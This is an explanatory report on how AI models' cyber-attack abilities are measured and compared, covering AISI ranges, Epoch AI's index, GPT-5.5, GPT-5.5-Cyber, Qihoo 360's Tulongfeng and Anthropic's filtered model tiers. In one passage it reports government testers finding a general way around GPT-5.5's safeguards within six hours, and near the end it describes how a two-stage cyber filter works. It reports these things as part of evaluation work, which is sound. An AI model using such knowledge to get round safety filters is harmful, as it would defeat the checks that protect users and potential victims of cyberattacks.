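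A few attempts can be enough to tell two models apart if the test is the right difficulty. By December AISI had built several harder ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models solved the hardest range in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Even five successes in five attempts against none in five would give a p-value below 0.01.

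### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June, Epoch AI tried to get around the weaknesses of single tests by combining about fifteen of them in an index, using the same basic idea as CAISI's. The important additions were two new tests of building exploits. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and gives partial credit across 16 steps. ExploitGym covers 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other programs. Some of these flaws can't lead to a working exploit, so Epoch AI set the attainable maximum at 65%. It says its results would barely change with any maximum of 50% or more, so ExploitGym doesn't have CyberGym's problem to the same degree.

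Epoch AI then fitted a straight line to the index's progress since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of that line each new model was. The seven-month lead it found for Mythos Preview was for the newer checkpoint, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The older checkpoint of Mythos Preview was very close to GPT-5.5, which supports AISI's April finding within its limited scope.

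The two intervals overlap between three and five months, but the models could still differ, because the comparison depends on the uncertainty in the four-month gap. If the two errors were independent, the 90% interval on that gap would run from about minus half a month to plus ten months. But both estimates use the same trend line, so some of the error cancels and the true interval is probably narrower. GPT-5.5 also came out about two weeks later, when the trend was slightly higher, so the difference in ability is closer to three and a half months of progress than four. Epoch AI calls Mythos Preview "much better than GPT-5.5" at developing exploits. That is probably true, but these intervals can't support "much".

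*How good is Mythos?* had reached nearly the opposite result a month earlier. It pooled the cyber tests then available and put Mythos Preview less than a month ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 about 1.4 months ahead. The June estimate deserves more weight because the earlier one took its AISI scores from the older checkpoint, relied heavily on CyberGym, and could not use the results that Epoch AI later drew on. But one of the earlier paper's objections, about release dates, still stands. A trend line normally dates a model from its general release, and Mythos Preview had only an announcement date and a restricted release. If the other models also existed for weeks or months before the public could buy them, the mismatch makes Mythos Preview look further ahead than it was.

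The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI attributes much of Mythos Preview's lead to ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-Bench. AISI's May results on The Last Ones are therefore already in the index and don't count as separate support. The three completions of Cooling Tower are not in it, because AISI gave no average number of steps for that range. SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain, is Anthropic's own benchmark, and Anthropic itself reported Mythos Preview's perfect score on it.

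CyScenarioBench, an unsaturated test from the security company Irregular, shows a much smaller gap. Across its 11 long attack scenarios, Mythos Preview averaged 29.2%, according to Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 averaged 26%, according to OpenAI. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that scores from different laboratories are comparable. With so few scenarios, the three-point gap is inconclusive, but it fits a modest lead better than a large one.

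XBOW's private test of how well models find flaws in web applications also favours Mythos Preview, but by less than its chart suggests. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, the chart shows the ratio of flaws found to flaws missed, which was about 11 for Mythos Preview and 7.5 for GPT-5.5. These ratios correspond to success rates of about 92% and 88%. The scale is defensible, because Mythos Preview missed about 30% fewer flaws, and a defender may care most about missed flaws. But one bar is about 50% taller than the other, so a reader could easily think the difference in success rates is much larger than four percentage points.

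The newer Mythos Preview was probably better than GPT-5.5 at building exploits and carrying out long attacks. The most direct evidence comes from the two ranges and the new exploit benchmarks. The size of the lead is uncertain, and it was probably smaller for finding flaws.

### Equal tokens or equal money

AISI gave the models the same number of tokens in all of its comparisons, which is the natural choice for measuring ability. But *How good is Mythos?* estimates that GPT-5.5 cost a fifth to a quarter as much per token as Mythos Preview. For the price of one attempt with Mythos Preview, a customer could make four or five with GPT-5.5, or let a single attempt run longer. Longer runs improve results, and AISI found that recent models gain the most from a higher token limit.

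The effect of price on The Last Ones is easy to estimate. If a model costs $c$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $q$, it will cost on average $c/q$ to obtain one success. The ratio between the two models is then

$$\frac{c_M / q_M}{c_G / q_G} = \frac{c_M}{c_G} \times \frac{q_G}{q_M}$$

where $M$ stands for Mythos Preview and $G$ for GPT-5.5. With the April counts, Mythos Preview costs 2.7 to 3.3 times as much per success. With the May counts, it still costs 2 to 2.5 times as much, although it succeeds twice as often. If GPT-5.5 really succeeds 30% of the time, Mythos Preview couldn't catch up on this measure even by succeeding every time.

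These figures are rough, because the counts are small and a successful attempt may end before it uses up its tokens. They also apply only to tasks that both models can do. GPT-5.5 failed all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, and its lower price doesn't help if it can't complete the task. But ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, so it might have succeeded with more attempts or a larger budget.

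XBOW found the same trade-off. After accounting for cost, it judged Mythos Preview reasonably efficient for users who need high accuracy, but not the best model on XBOW's benchmarks. It said that giving GPT-5.5 more time was often the better option. A defender with a fixed budget might therefore have been right to choose GPT-5.5 even if Mythos Preview was the more capable model. Cost matters less to a government that wants to know the most an attacker could do.

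### How "similar" became "as good as"

The finding became stronger as other writers repeated it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* described it as similar to Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, "if slightly worse". That was a fair reading of GPT-5.5's one success in ten against Mythos's three. On 30 April AISI reported similar performance "on our cyber evaluations". The same day, Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, wrote that AISI had tested GPT-5.5's ability to find security vulnerabilities and judged it comparable to Mythos. The Decoder's headline used "matches" but kept the qualifier "in cyber attack tests". The Ars Technica report that Slashdot quotes also swapped the two models' counts for The Last Ones, giving GPT-5.5 three successes and Mythos Preview two.

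On 5 May, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) was more cautious about the ranking, calling GPT-5.5 "nearly as good at finding and exploiting software bugs". Schneier (2026) dropped all the limits in the headline, *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, but wrote only "comparable" in the text. Schneier posted it on the morning of 13 May, the same day AISI published the stronger results for Mythos Preview.

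"As good as" means equivalent, or at least not inferior, and AISI's data could not support either claim. The skill being compared had also changed. AISI's tasks require a model to find weaknesses in small, self-contained systems built to be broken into, whereas Anthropic's best-known claim was about finding unknown flaws in large, real programs. Epoch AI says that no unsaturated public benchmark measures how well models find flaws in source code, so nobody had good grounds for saying the models were equally good at it.

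Willison and Schneier both added that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos, was generally available, but the public product's safeguards blocked many of the requests on which such a test depends. OpenAI had given AISI a checkpoint that refused fewer cyber requests, and Axios notes that only vetted defenders could get versions with looser limits. Still, AISI's testers needed only six hours to develop a general way around the safeguards. OpenAI then updated them, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. An ordinary customer's GPT-5.5 was therefore not simply a public equivalent of Mythos Preview, even if the underlying models were equal.

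The looser claim that the two models were in the same class has held up better. GPT-5.5 finished a range that no model before Mythos Preview had completed, and did so within weeks, although Anthropic's Logan Graham had expected rivals to need at least six months. In July AISI still named the two together as showing some of the largest jumps in cyber ability since it began testing. By then OpenAI led on The Last Ones, with GPT-5.6 Sol outperforming Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

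## GPT-5.5-Cyber: one restricted model compared with another

GPT-5.5 was on general sale, so outsiders could examine at least one side of AISI's comparison. OpenAI also made a version called GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it offered only to vetted security specialists. Journalists compared it with Anthropic's Mythos models, which were restricted too, so very few people could test both. An unnamed source first made the comparison in April, and no one published a score to support it until late June.

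### From a source to a score

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported that OpenAI was finalising a model "similar to Mythos" for a small group of companies. It attributed this to "a source familiar" and named neither the model nor any test. Two days later, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release a cybersecurity product to selected partners. The original headline and story had wrongly said that OpenAI was limiting the release of its next general model, known as Spud, and Axios corrected them to say that the product was separate from Spud.

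The product turned out to be GPT-5.4-Cyber, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), and Spud became GPT-5.5. The source therefore probably meant GPT-5.4-Cyber, but may have meant Spud, for which the claim is much more plausible. On AISI's expert tasks, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than the early Mythos Preview, while the ordinary GPT-5.4 scored 16 points lower than Mythos Preview. Specialised training would have had to close that gap for GPT-5.4-Cyber to match Mythos Preview. OpenAI did not make the comparison itself. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) calls GPT-5.4-Cyber OpenAI's apparent answer to Mythos, but notes that OpenAI's announcement never mentions Anthropic.

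OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced GPT-5.5-Cyber on 30 April as "a frontier cybersecurity model", in a post that Neowin reproduces. But when OpenAI released the preview on 7 May, it wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that it did not expect the preview to beat GPT-5.5 on every cyber test. The same day, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* quoted a source who considered GPT-5.5-Cyber about equal to Mythos. The only measurements in that article are AISI's counts for The Last Ones, which are for GPT-5.5, not GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the two OpenAI models were about equally capable, the source's claim was reasonable for the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI published stronger results for the newer checkpoint on 13 May.

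On 22 June OpenAI released an updated model under the same name. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that it scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws from a description, and calls this a new state of the art. *Daybreak* doesn't name Mythos, but claiming the best score implies that the model beat it. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* compares the score with 83.8% for Mythos 5, the restricted successor to Mythos Preview. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* gives the same two figures.

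| Date | Model | What OpenAI stated | What a source told Axios | What journalists wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Not named | – | "similar to Mythos" | – |
| 14 April | GPT-5.4-Cyber | "trained to be cyber-permissive" | – | "OpenAI's answer to Claude Mythos" (Willison) |
| 7 May | GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | "not intended to significantly increase cyber capability beyond GPT‑5.5" | "roughly on par with Mythos" | "its Mythos rival" (Axios) |
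| 22 June | GPT-5.5-Cyber, full version | "both more permissive and more capable" | – | "rivals the capabilities of Mythos" (Axios) |

### More capable or more permissive

A model's capability, meaning how hard a task it can solve, is different from its permissiveness, meaning how many tasks it agrees to attempt. A filter outside the model may block a cyber request, or the model may decline it because of its training. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme loosens the filters for vetted defenders, and for the Cyber models OpenAI also changed the training. OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that GPT-5.4-Cyber declined legitimate security work less often and had a new capability, analysing compiled programs without their source code.

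Most benchmarks count a refusal as a failure. If a model attempts a share $a$ of the tasks and solves a share $k$ of those it attempts, its score is

$$s = a \times k$$

A developer can therefore raise $s$ without making the model better at security work. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored poorly partly because it kept stopping to ask the user for confirmation.

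OpenAI tested the June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber against GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks. The last column gives the share of tasks GPT-5.5 would have had to refuse for refusals alone to explain the whole difference in scores. This assumes that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused none and that the refused tasks were of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
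| SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in complex software) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |

OpenAI's announcement gives no refusal rates for these tests. A few refusals could easily account for the gain on CyberGym. GPT-5.5 would have had to decline a third of the tasks on ExploitGym for refusals to account for the gain there, so that gain probably reflects some real improvement in skill, as OpenAI says.

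OpenAI did publish a refusal measurement in August, when it introduced the next model in the series, GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of a set of sensitive security requests and GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0%, even with the outside filters removed for approved defenders. Yet Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, under the standard limit of 300 turns. A model that declines nearly everything in one setting can get the top score in another, probably because it treats a contained test differently from a bare request. Testers therefore can't correct a benchmark score with a refusal rate measured elsewhere and have to count refusals during the benchmark itself.

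A defender who wants to get work done may not care why one model completes more of it than another. But a government that wants to know how much damage a model could do needs to know $k$, because an attacker may find a way around the refusals.

### A lead of 27 tasks

Axios called CyberGym "an internal benchmark" in *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) and again in its later article on the White House. That description wrongly suggests that OpenAI wrote the test, which makes the score look less trustworthy in one respect than it is. OpenAI ran the test internally, but Wang, Shi and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published it in 2025. Each of its 1,507 tasks is built on a real, repaired flaw in one of 188 open-source projects. The model must produce an input that crashes the old version of the program but not the repaired one.

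Because the test is public, Wang and colleagues checked whether four models from 2025 had seen the software flaws in it during training. They found no significant difference between each model's results on flaws disclosed before its training data ended and on those disclosed after. The newest flaw in the set dates from April 2025, so nobody can repeat the check on a model whose training data runs past that date.

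The lead of 1.8 percentage points amounts to about 27 tasks. If each developer ran all 1,507 tasks once, and the results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval for the difference, in points, is

$$1.8 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.856 \times 0.144 + 0.838 \times 0.162}{1507}} \approx 1.8 \pm 2.6$$

or about −0.8 to +4.4. It includes zero, so the scores don't show that GPT-5.5-Cyber was better.

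The true uncertainty could be smaller or larger. It could be smaller because, in a task-by-task comparison, a lead of 27 tasks would be statistically significant if the models disagreed on fewer than about 190 tasks, an eighth of the total. It could be larger because the tasks are not fully independent. More than a third come from ten projects, and a model that does badly on one project will probably fail several of its tasks.

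Differences in set-up could matter more than chance. OpenAI tested its own model, and Anthropic presumably tested Mythos 5 in its own harness. When Wang and colleagues ran one model in four harnesses, the totals were similar, although the model solved different tasks in each. Increasing the amount of reasoning had a much larger effect, raising GPT-5's score from 7.7% at the minimal setting to 22.0% at the high setting on a sample of 300 tasks. A developer's reported score for a single model can also change. Anthropic first reported 67% for Claude Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, and Epoch AI later changed its own entry to 74% to match a note in Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7. That change is nearly four times the lead of GPT-5.5-Cyber over Mythos 5. Refusals could also explain the lead, if Mythos 5 refused about 2% of the tasks and GPT-5.5-Cyber refused none.

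Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, which is another reason to discount the gap. *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, by the security company depthfirst, supports this view, finding that some of the remaining failures come from the harness or from descriptions that don't match the repair. It also reports that several companies claim scores above 90%, which suggests there was still a little room above 85.6%. But CyberGym seems to separate strong models poorly. Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview by only 0.7 points on CyberGym, compared with 7.5 points on the much smaller CyScenarioBench.

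The statistics give more support to a claim that GPT-5.5-Cyber was no worse than Mythos 5. The 90% interval for the difference in scores runs from about −0.4 to +4.0, so if the set-ups had matched and a margin of even one point had been fixed in advance, the result would have supported that claim for CyberGym. "Rivals Mythos 5 at reproducing known flaws" would then have been a fair summary. "Rivals the capabilities of Mythos" goes much further, because in CyberGym the model is told what the flaw is and only has to cause a crash, so the benchmark tests neither finding unknown flaws nor building working exploits.

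The broader wording mattered politically. Export controls at the time barred Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its models, and Axios asked why OpenAI could release a comparable model without similar restrictions. The question is reasonable if the two models were equally dangerous, but results from 27 tasks on a nearly saturated test can't show that.

### What would settle the comparison

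A single tester would need access to both Mythos 5 and the 22 June version of GPT-5.5-Cyber. The tester would have to give both models equal budgets and the same tasks, hard enough that neither scores near the maximum, and report refusals separately from failed attempts. The version date matters because Epoch AI's cyber index, published on 11 June, already includes a CyberGym result listed as GPT-5.5-Cyber, which must come from an earlier version.

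The benchmark in *ExploitGym* (2026) would be a better choice than CyberGym, since its 898 tasks leave far more room for improvement, but OpenAI published no Mythos 5 score on it, and readers can't safely fill the gap from other sources. The Aggregate Digest, a newsletter that collects benchmark results, lists Mythos Preview first among seven models with 157 successes, or 17.5%, while OpenAI's run gave the ordinary GPT-5.5 nearly 26%. OpenAI's set-up probably differed from the one behind the published counts, because otherwise GPT-5.5 would be clearly better than Mythos Preview at building exploits, the opposite of what Epoch AI concluded partly from ExploitGym results. In August OpenAI was using a "new internal implementation" of the test, so even its own later scores may not be comparable with those from June.

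Two companies can also report scores on the same benchmark without having run the same tasks. A footnote to the results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that each laboratory's CyScenarioBench scores rest on "unique tasks". This weakens any comparison between companies on this test, although Irregular had told Epoch AI in June that the scores were comparable.

Two companies could make a comparison of their models much fairer without giving up control of them. Anthropic says its ExploitBench comparison used the same harness and a 300-turn limit for all models. It ran the Claude models itself, then sent the results and transcripts to the benchmark's authors, who verified them. If OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber, outsiders would still have to trust both companies to submit every run, but they would know that the models had the same harness and turn limit.

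*CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a harder successor to CyberGym from the same group, is another candidate. Its 920 tasks require a model to find a flaw, prove it and repair it, and the group has published the data and the harness. By Singh's formula, 920 tasks would be enough to confirm equivalence within five points even if the two models disagreed on 30% of them. In *GPT-5.5-Cyber gets a real benchmark*, Dawn Song (2026), one of CyberGym's creators, congratulated OpenAI on its score and pointed to a new public observatory for reproducible tests. Her congratulations are not an independent check of the score.

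Government testers are best placed to run such a comparison. OpenAI says CAISI worked with it to test GPT-5.5-Cyber before release, and OpenAI had earlier given CAISI and AISI access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. The closest published test since June is the AISI run that The Decoder covered in July. The OpenAI model that beat Mythos 5 in that test was GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer general model, so the result is weak evidence about GPT-5.5-Cyber.

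No one appears to have published a direct test of the June GPT-5.5-Cyber against Mythos 5 by early December. OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber seven weeks after the June update, and in the text of that announcement it compared the new model only with other OpenAI models.

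## Qihoo 360's Tulongfeng: a security system presented as China's Mythos

On 24 June 2026, two days after OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, the founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, Zhou Hongyi, introduced Tulongfeng, a tool that searches software for flaws, at a conference in Beijing. OpenAI and Anthropic had published scores on the same benchmark, but Qihoo 360 offered no shared test. AsiaOne's *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the company called Tulongfeng a domestic answer to Mythos. In 财经网's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026), a 360 publicity text published by a Chinese business site, Zhou said that Tulongfeng already matched Mythos in capability. CBINEWS's trade report *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026) adds that he considered it better in some respects. His main evidence was that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws.

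Qihoo 360 had almost certainly never run Mythos. Anthropic gave the model only to approved organisations, and American export controls then barred foreign nationals from using it. Page (2026) reports in *Sanctioned Chinese cyber giant claims AI can rival Anthropic's Mythos* that the US Commerce Department had also put the company on a trade blacklist in 2020 because of suspected military ties, which the company denies. So "equal to Mythos" can only mean equal to what others had written about Mythos. The text doesn't specify which Mythos, the April preview or the newer Mythos 5.

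Outsiders can't test Tulongfeng either. 360 offered it first to selected Chinese companies and operators of critical infrastructure. *第一时间解读:360公司推出针对Claude Mythos的回应性产品*, by the Gartner analysts Chen, Zhao and Yu (2026), describes it as open only to partners in a domestic alliance.

### The claims in April

Qihoo 360 had made similar claims in April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to the Chinese news article *360发现全球高危漏洞 漏洞挖掘智能体首次披露* (古, 2026), the company's "vulnerability-discovery agent" had found close to 1,000 flaws. Zhou later credited Tulongfeng with finding two old Microsoft flaws that the company had already publicised in April, so Tulongfeng is apparently the same agent, or a later version of it, under a new name.

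| | April | June |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found in total | Close to 1,000 | 3,432 |
| Flaws confirmed by others | More than 50, all high-risk | 105 |
| Who confirmed them | Chinese national databases and software vendors | Chinese regulators |
| Old Microsoft flaws claimed | Windows (nearly 5 years old) and Office (8 years) | The same two, and Excel (10 years) |
| Who could use the tool | 360 | Selected Chinese organisations |

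Eugenio Benincasa, who studies Chinese cybersecurity at ETH Zurich, analysed the April claims for the blog Natto Thoughts. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm's AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos* reports that he thought 360's AI might be similar to Mythos at discovering flaws but did not seem to match the reasoning Anthropic had described. He considered Google's Big Sleep a closer comparison, because it speeds up separate stages of the research rather than carrying out the whole search on its own. His assessment supports a much weaker claim than the one Zhou made in June.

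### A model compared with a system

Tulongfeng is a system built on top of AI models, though TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils "China's version of Mythos"* calls it a model. Mythos is a single general-purpose model, which a user must put into a harness before it can search a large program. Tulongfeng is closer to a very elaborate harness. Its many agents each have their own job, run on existing Chinese models, and draw on techniques and malware samples that 360's specialists have collected over 20 years.

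According to CBINEWS, the agents divide the work among themselves. They consider how someone might attack a program, select its most exposed parts, and trace data across files to look for a flaw. Then they build an isolated copy of the software and try to show that the flaw is real. TechRadar quotes Zhou as saying that if Mythos is "a top-end chip", 360 is building "a complete machine". This comparison describes the system well, but it makes "equal to Mythos" hard to interpret.

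Anthropic and its partners also ran Mythos in harnesses, and engineers checked the results, so the discoveries credited to Mythos came from systems too. Let $Y(m, s)$ be the number of real flaws that model $m$ finds when it runs in system $s$, on fixed code and a fixed budget. Write $C$ for the Chinese models, $M$ for Mythos, $T$ for Tulongfeng's system and $A$ for Anthropic's. The difference between the two companies' results is then

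$$Y(C,T) - Y(M,A) = \big[Y(C,T) - Y(M,T)\big] + \big[Y(M,T) - Y(M,A)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the models and the second is the effect of the systems around them. If the totals were equal, 360's better engineering might have made up for weaker models, or both brackets might be near zero. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run Mythos inside Tulongfeng, which neither company is likely to allow.

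Comparing the complete systems would be easier. A tester would give both companies the same versions of programs that neither had searched before, with the same deadline and budget. The budget would have to include specialist staff hours, since otherwise 360 could win by assigning more people. The programs' maintainers would then judge the reports without knowing who had sent them. The result would help a company choose between the two products, but a government couldn't use it to judge how good China's models are.

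### What a count of flaws can show

The subtitle of *Qihoo 360* (Antipov, 2026) compares the 3,432 flaws found by Tulongfeng with 6,000 for Mythos, as if the two counts were directly comparable. That would put Tulongfeng's total at 57% of Mythos's. But Anthropic had also reported in June that its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Tulongfeng's total is 34% or less of that figure, even though 360's count isn't limited to those severities.

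Neither percentage measures ability, because the number of flaws found depends heavily on which code the company searched and for how long. As with Mythos Preview, the same tool would have found more flaws with a bigger budget. For at least one smaller count, 360 did say which software it had searched. Its May press release, which appeared as TechBullion's *A Chinese Team’s Bug-Hunting AI Draws International Notice*, reports 23 flaws across OpenClaw, an open-source platform for AI agents, and ten products derived from it. That is about two per product, in young and fast-growing software that probably has more easy flaws left than curl does. Derived products also tend to inherit code, so the total depends on whether 360 counted a shared flaw once or once for each product.

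Regulators had confirmed 105 of the 3,432 flaws, or 3%. The other 97% could still be genuine, because confirmation takes time, the total had grown by about 2,400 in roughly ten weeks, and 360 may not have submitted everything. The number of genuine flaws could be anywhere from 105 to 3,432, and it should be near the upper end if Tulongfeng's automatic checks work as described. 360 could support that by having outsiders examine a random sample of 100 unconfirmed findings.

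It is also unclear how many of the 105 flaws were high-risk. 财经网 says they were confirmed and that several of the tool's finds were high-risk, while CBINEWS reports that regulators confirmed all 105 as high-risk. The April figure of more than 50 covered only high-risk flaws. If the June figure covers every severity, the number of confirmed high-risk flaws may have grown little while the total more than tripled.

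People may have done much of the work. At the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, 360 said its AI system had contributed to about half of the flaws its team found, according to SecurityWeek. "Contributed to" could mean that the system found a flaw alone, or that it selected files for a specialist to read. In June Zhou credited all 3,432 flaws to Tulongfeng without explaining how much his staff had done.

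360's totals include flaws but not exploits, so even if accurate, they don't measure exploit development, where Epoch AI found the clearest evidence of Mythos Preview's lead. According to 古, 360's system also automates parts of exploit development.

### What public vulnerability records prove

Some of 360's individual finds are easier to check than its totals. Software companies and researchers give publicly known flaws a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which anyone can use to look up the affected products, the severity and often the finders' names. 360's most striking example was CVE-2026-32190, an Office flaw that it said had gone unnoticed for eight years until its agent found it within minutes.

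Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-32190* (2026) confirms that the flaw existed, that Microsoft rated it critical, and that a fix was available on 14 April. It credits an anonymous finder and, separately, three named people at "Vulnerability Research Institute". The entry doesn't mention 360, but the company said Microsoft had thanked it for this find, so the three are presumably 360's researchers. The anonymous credit suggests that somebody else found the flaw too.

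The entry contains nothing about AI or how long the search took. The affected products include Office 2016, which is consistent with an old flaw but doesn't establish its age, since a later update could have introduced the flaw. Microsoft can confirm a flaw from a researcher's report without knowing how the researcher found it.

360's claim of "within minutes" would be hard to interpret even if the company published the log. AISLE's experiments showed that a flaw is much easier to recognise once somebody has selected the right piece of code, and 360 may have started timing from that point. If an agent spends five minutes on each of 1,000 components and finds one flaw, the full search takes about 83 hours, even though the agent spent only five minutes on the component containing the flaw.

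The record for the Windows flaw, CVE-2026-24293, is less favourable to 360. As of 11 March, Microsoft's *MSRC_CVE-2026-24293* (2026) credited researchers from the security companies DEVCORE and Enki WhiteHat, along with two people listed without an employer, one of them under an alias. SecurityWeek saw these credits as a reason to doubt 360's claim. They are, but they don't refute it, because several teams can find the same flaw independently, and 360 said it had reported this one to China's national database. PremierePC's *CVE-2026-24293* (2026) reproduces a notice from 29 May that Microsoft had updated an acknowledgement, without identifying whose. If that update added 360, Zhou was right to say in June that Microsoft had recognised the find.

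Another Microsoft flaw shows that a discovery can be publicly credited to AI. In March Krebs on Security (2026) reported that XBOW's autonomous agent had discovered CVE-2026-21536, which a security engineer at Immersive called one of the first officially recognised Windows flaws identified by an AI agent. This is better evidence of AI discovery than an entry naming three people, though it still depends partly on XBOW's account of how its agent worked.

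The lack of public records for most of the 3,432 flaws is weak evidence against 360. SecurityWeek noted in April that only a few dozen public CVEs credited Anthropic, although the company claimed thousands of discoveries. Companies often keep a flaw secret until users can install a fix, and Chinese law requires researchers to report flaws to the government before they publish them. But outsiders had tested Mythos Preview through AISI's cyber range and Mozilla's work on Firefox, and Tulongfeng has no comparable result.

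The Tianfu Cup comes closest to an independent test, because 360 competed against other teams. Its first-place finish is good evidence that its researchers and tools are strong together. But the result only compares 360 with the other entrants, and the estimate that AI contributed to half of its finds comes from 360 itself.

### The 20 to 30% gap

Zhou said that Chinese models still had "a 20%-30% gap in base capability" compared with American ones. Admissions of weakness are usually more credible than boasts, and CAISI's tests also put DeepSeek's best model behind the American frontier. But the admission hurt Zhou's pitch less than it seems to, because it concerned Chinese models in general, while he was selling a system that is supposed to make up for their weakness. It also supported his argument that China should start searching for flaws now rather than wait for its models to catch up.

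The size of the gap is much less informative, because Zhou gave no scale. Suppose an American model solves 80% of a set of tasks. A Chinese model that is "25% behind" would solve 60% if Zhou meant a quarter fewer tasks, 55% if he meant 25 percentage points, and 75% if he meant that its odds of success are a quarter lower (3:1 instead of 4:1).

The choice of tasks and rival matters at least as much. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 27 to 30% lower than Claude Opus 4.6 on the three tests where they differed most, which happens to fit Zhou's figure. The two were about level on the other six tests. V4 Pro scored 42 to 55% lower than GPT-5.5 on the same three tests.

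Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, instead estimated when China would have a "Mythos"-class model. He expected one before the first quarter of 2027, according to The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. This estimate is easier to check, if people can agree on which models belong in the class. It also implies that China had no such model in June, so Zhou's claim could be true only if 360's system made up for the whole gap between Chinese models and Mythos.

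### Why the system may still be strong

A good system could make up a surprisingly large part of that difference. Suppose a strong model finds a certain flaw in 20% of its attempts, and a weaker model in 15%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a model with success rate $q$ finds the flaw at least once in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-q)^k$$

The strong model needs 11 attempts to exceed a 90% chance of finding the flaw, and the weaker one needs 15. A company with a cheap model can afford four more attempts. In practice, though, one model's attempts tend to fail in similar ways, and repetition doesn't help with a flaw beyond the model's ability. The system must also pick out the one correct report among the false ones, so Tulongfeng's automatic testing could matter more than the number of its agents.

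AISLE's experiments provide some evidence that this works. With its scanner, a cheap model usually found the FreeBSD flaw, which other models had failed to identify fully from a plain prompt. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* lists AISLE's work with cheaper models among the three most common arguments of Mythos's sceptics. 360 has far more experience of this work than most AI developers and, judging by Microsoft's Office record, probably made at least one serious find itself. It would be surprising if Tulongfeng found nothing of value.

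The tool also doesn't have to match Mythos to matter. Benincasa told Insurance Journal that even if 360 had overstated some claims, the announcements pointed to maturing abilities. He was particularly concerned that researchers must report flaws to Chinese security agencies, which can use those flaws for intrusions. A weaker tool could do more damage than a stronger one if its findings go straight to a government and the stronger tool's go to the people who fix the software.

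None of this shows that Tulongfeng equals Mythos, and the claim deserves little weight until somebody tests it. Page found in June that 360 had published no technical evidence and that nobody had independently verified its findings. No independent test appears to have come out by early December. 360's Chinese partners could supply some evidence without giving foreigners access. For example, the operating-system developer Kylin could publish how many of Tulongfeng's reports its engineers accepted and rejected, and how serious the accepted flaws were.

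## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model, two tiers, and scores that mix models

Qihoo 360 compared a system built around several models with a single model. Claude Fable 5's answers can also come from more than one model, because Claude Opus 4.8 can take over when a filter blocks a request. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Mythos 5, which is the same model with some of the filters removed. Anyone could pay for Fable 5, while Mythos 5 went to the members of Project Glasswing who already had Mythos Preview.

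Both tiers cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, so they differed only in what the model would answer and for whom. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology filters off. In its launch post, Anthropic calls this version Fable 5 in one place and Mythos 5 in another, so a tester can't always tell from the tier's name which filters are active.

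### From a question to an answer

The filters screen for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, frontier AI development, and "distillation", which means collecting a model's answers to train a competitor. Anthropic's system card describes a two-stage cyber filter. A probe checks the model's internal activity on all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block the exchange.

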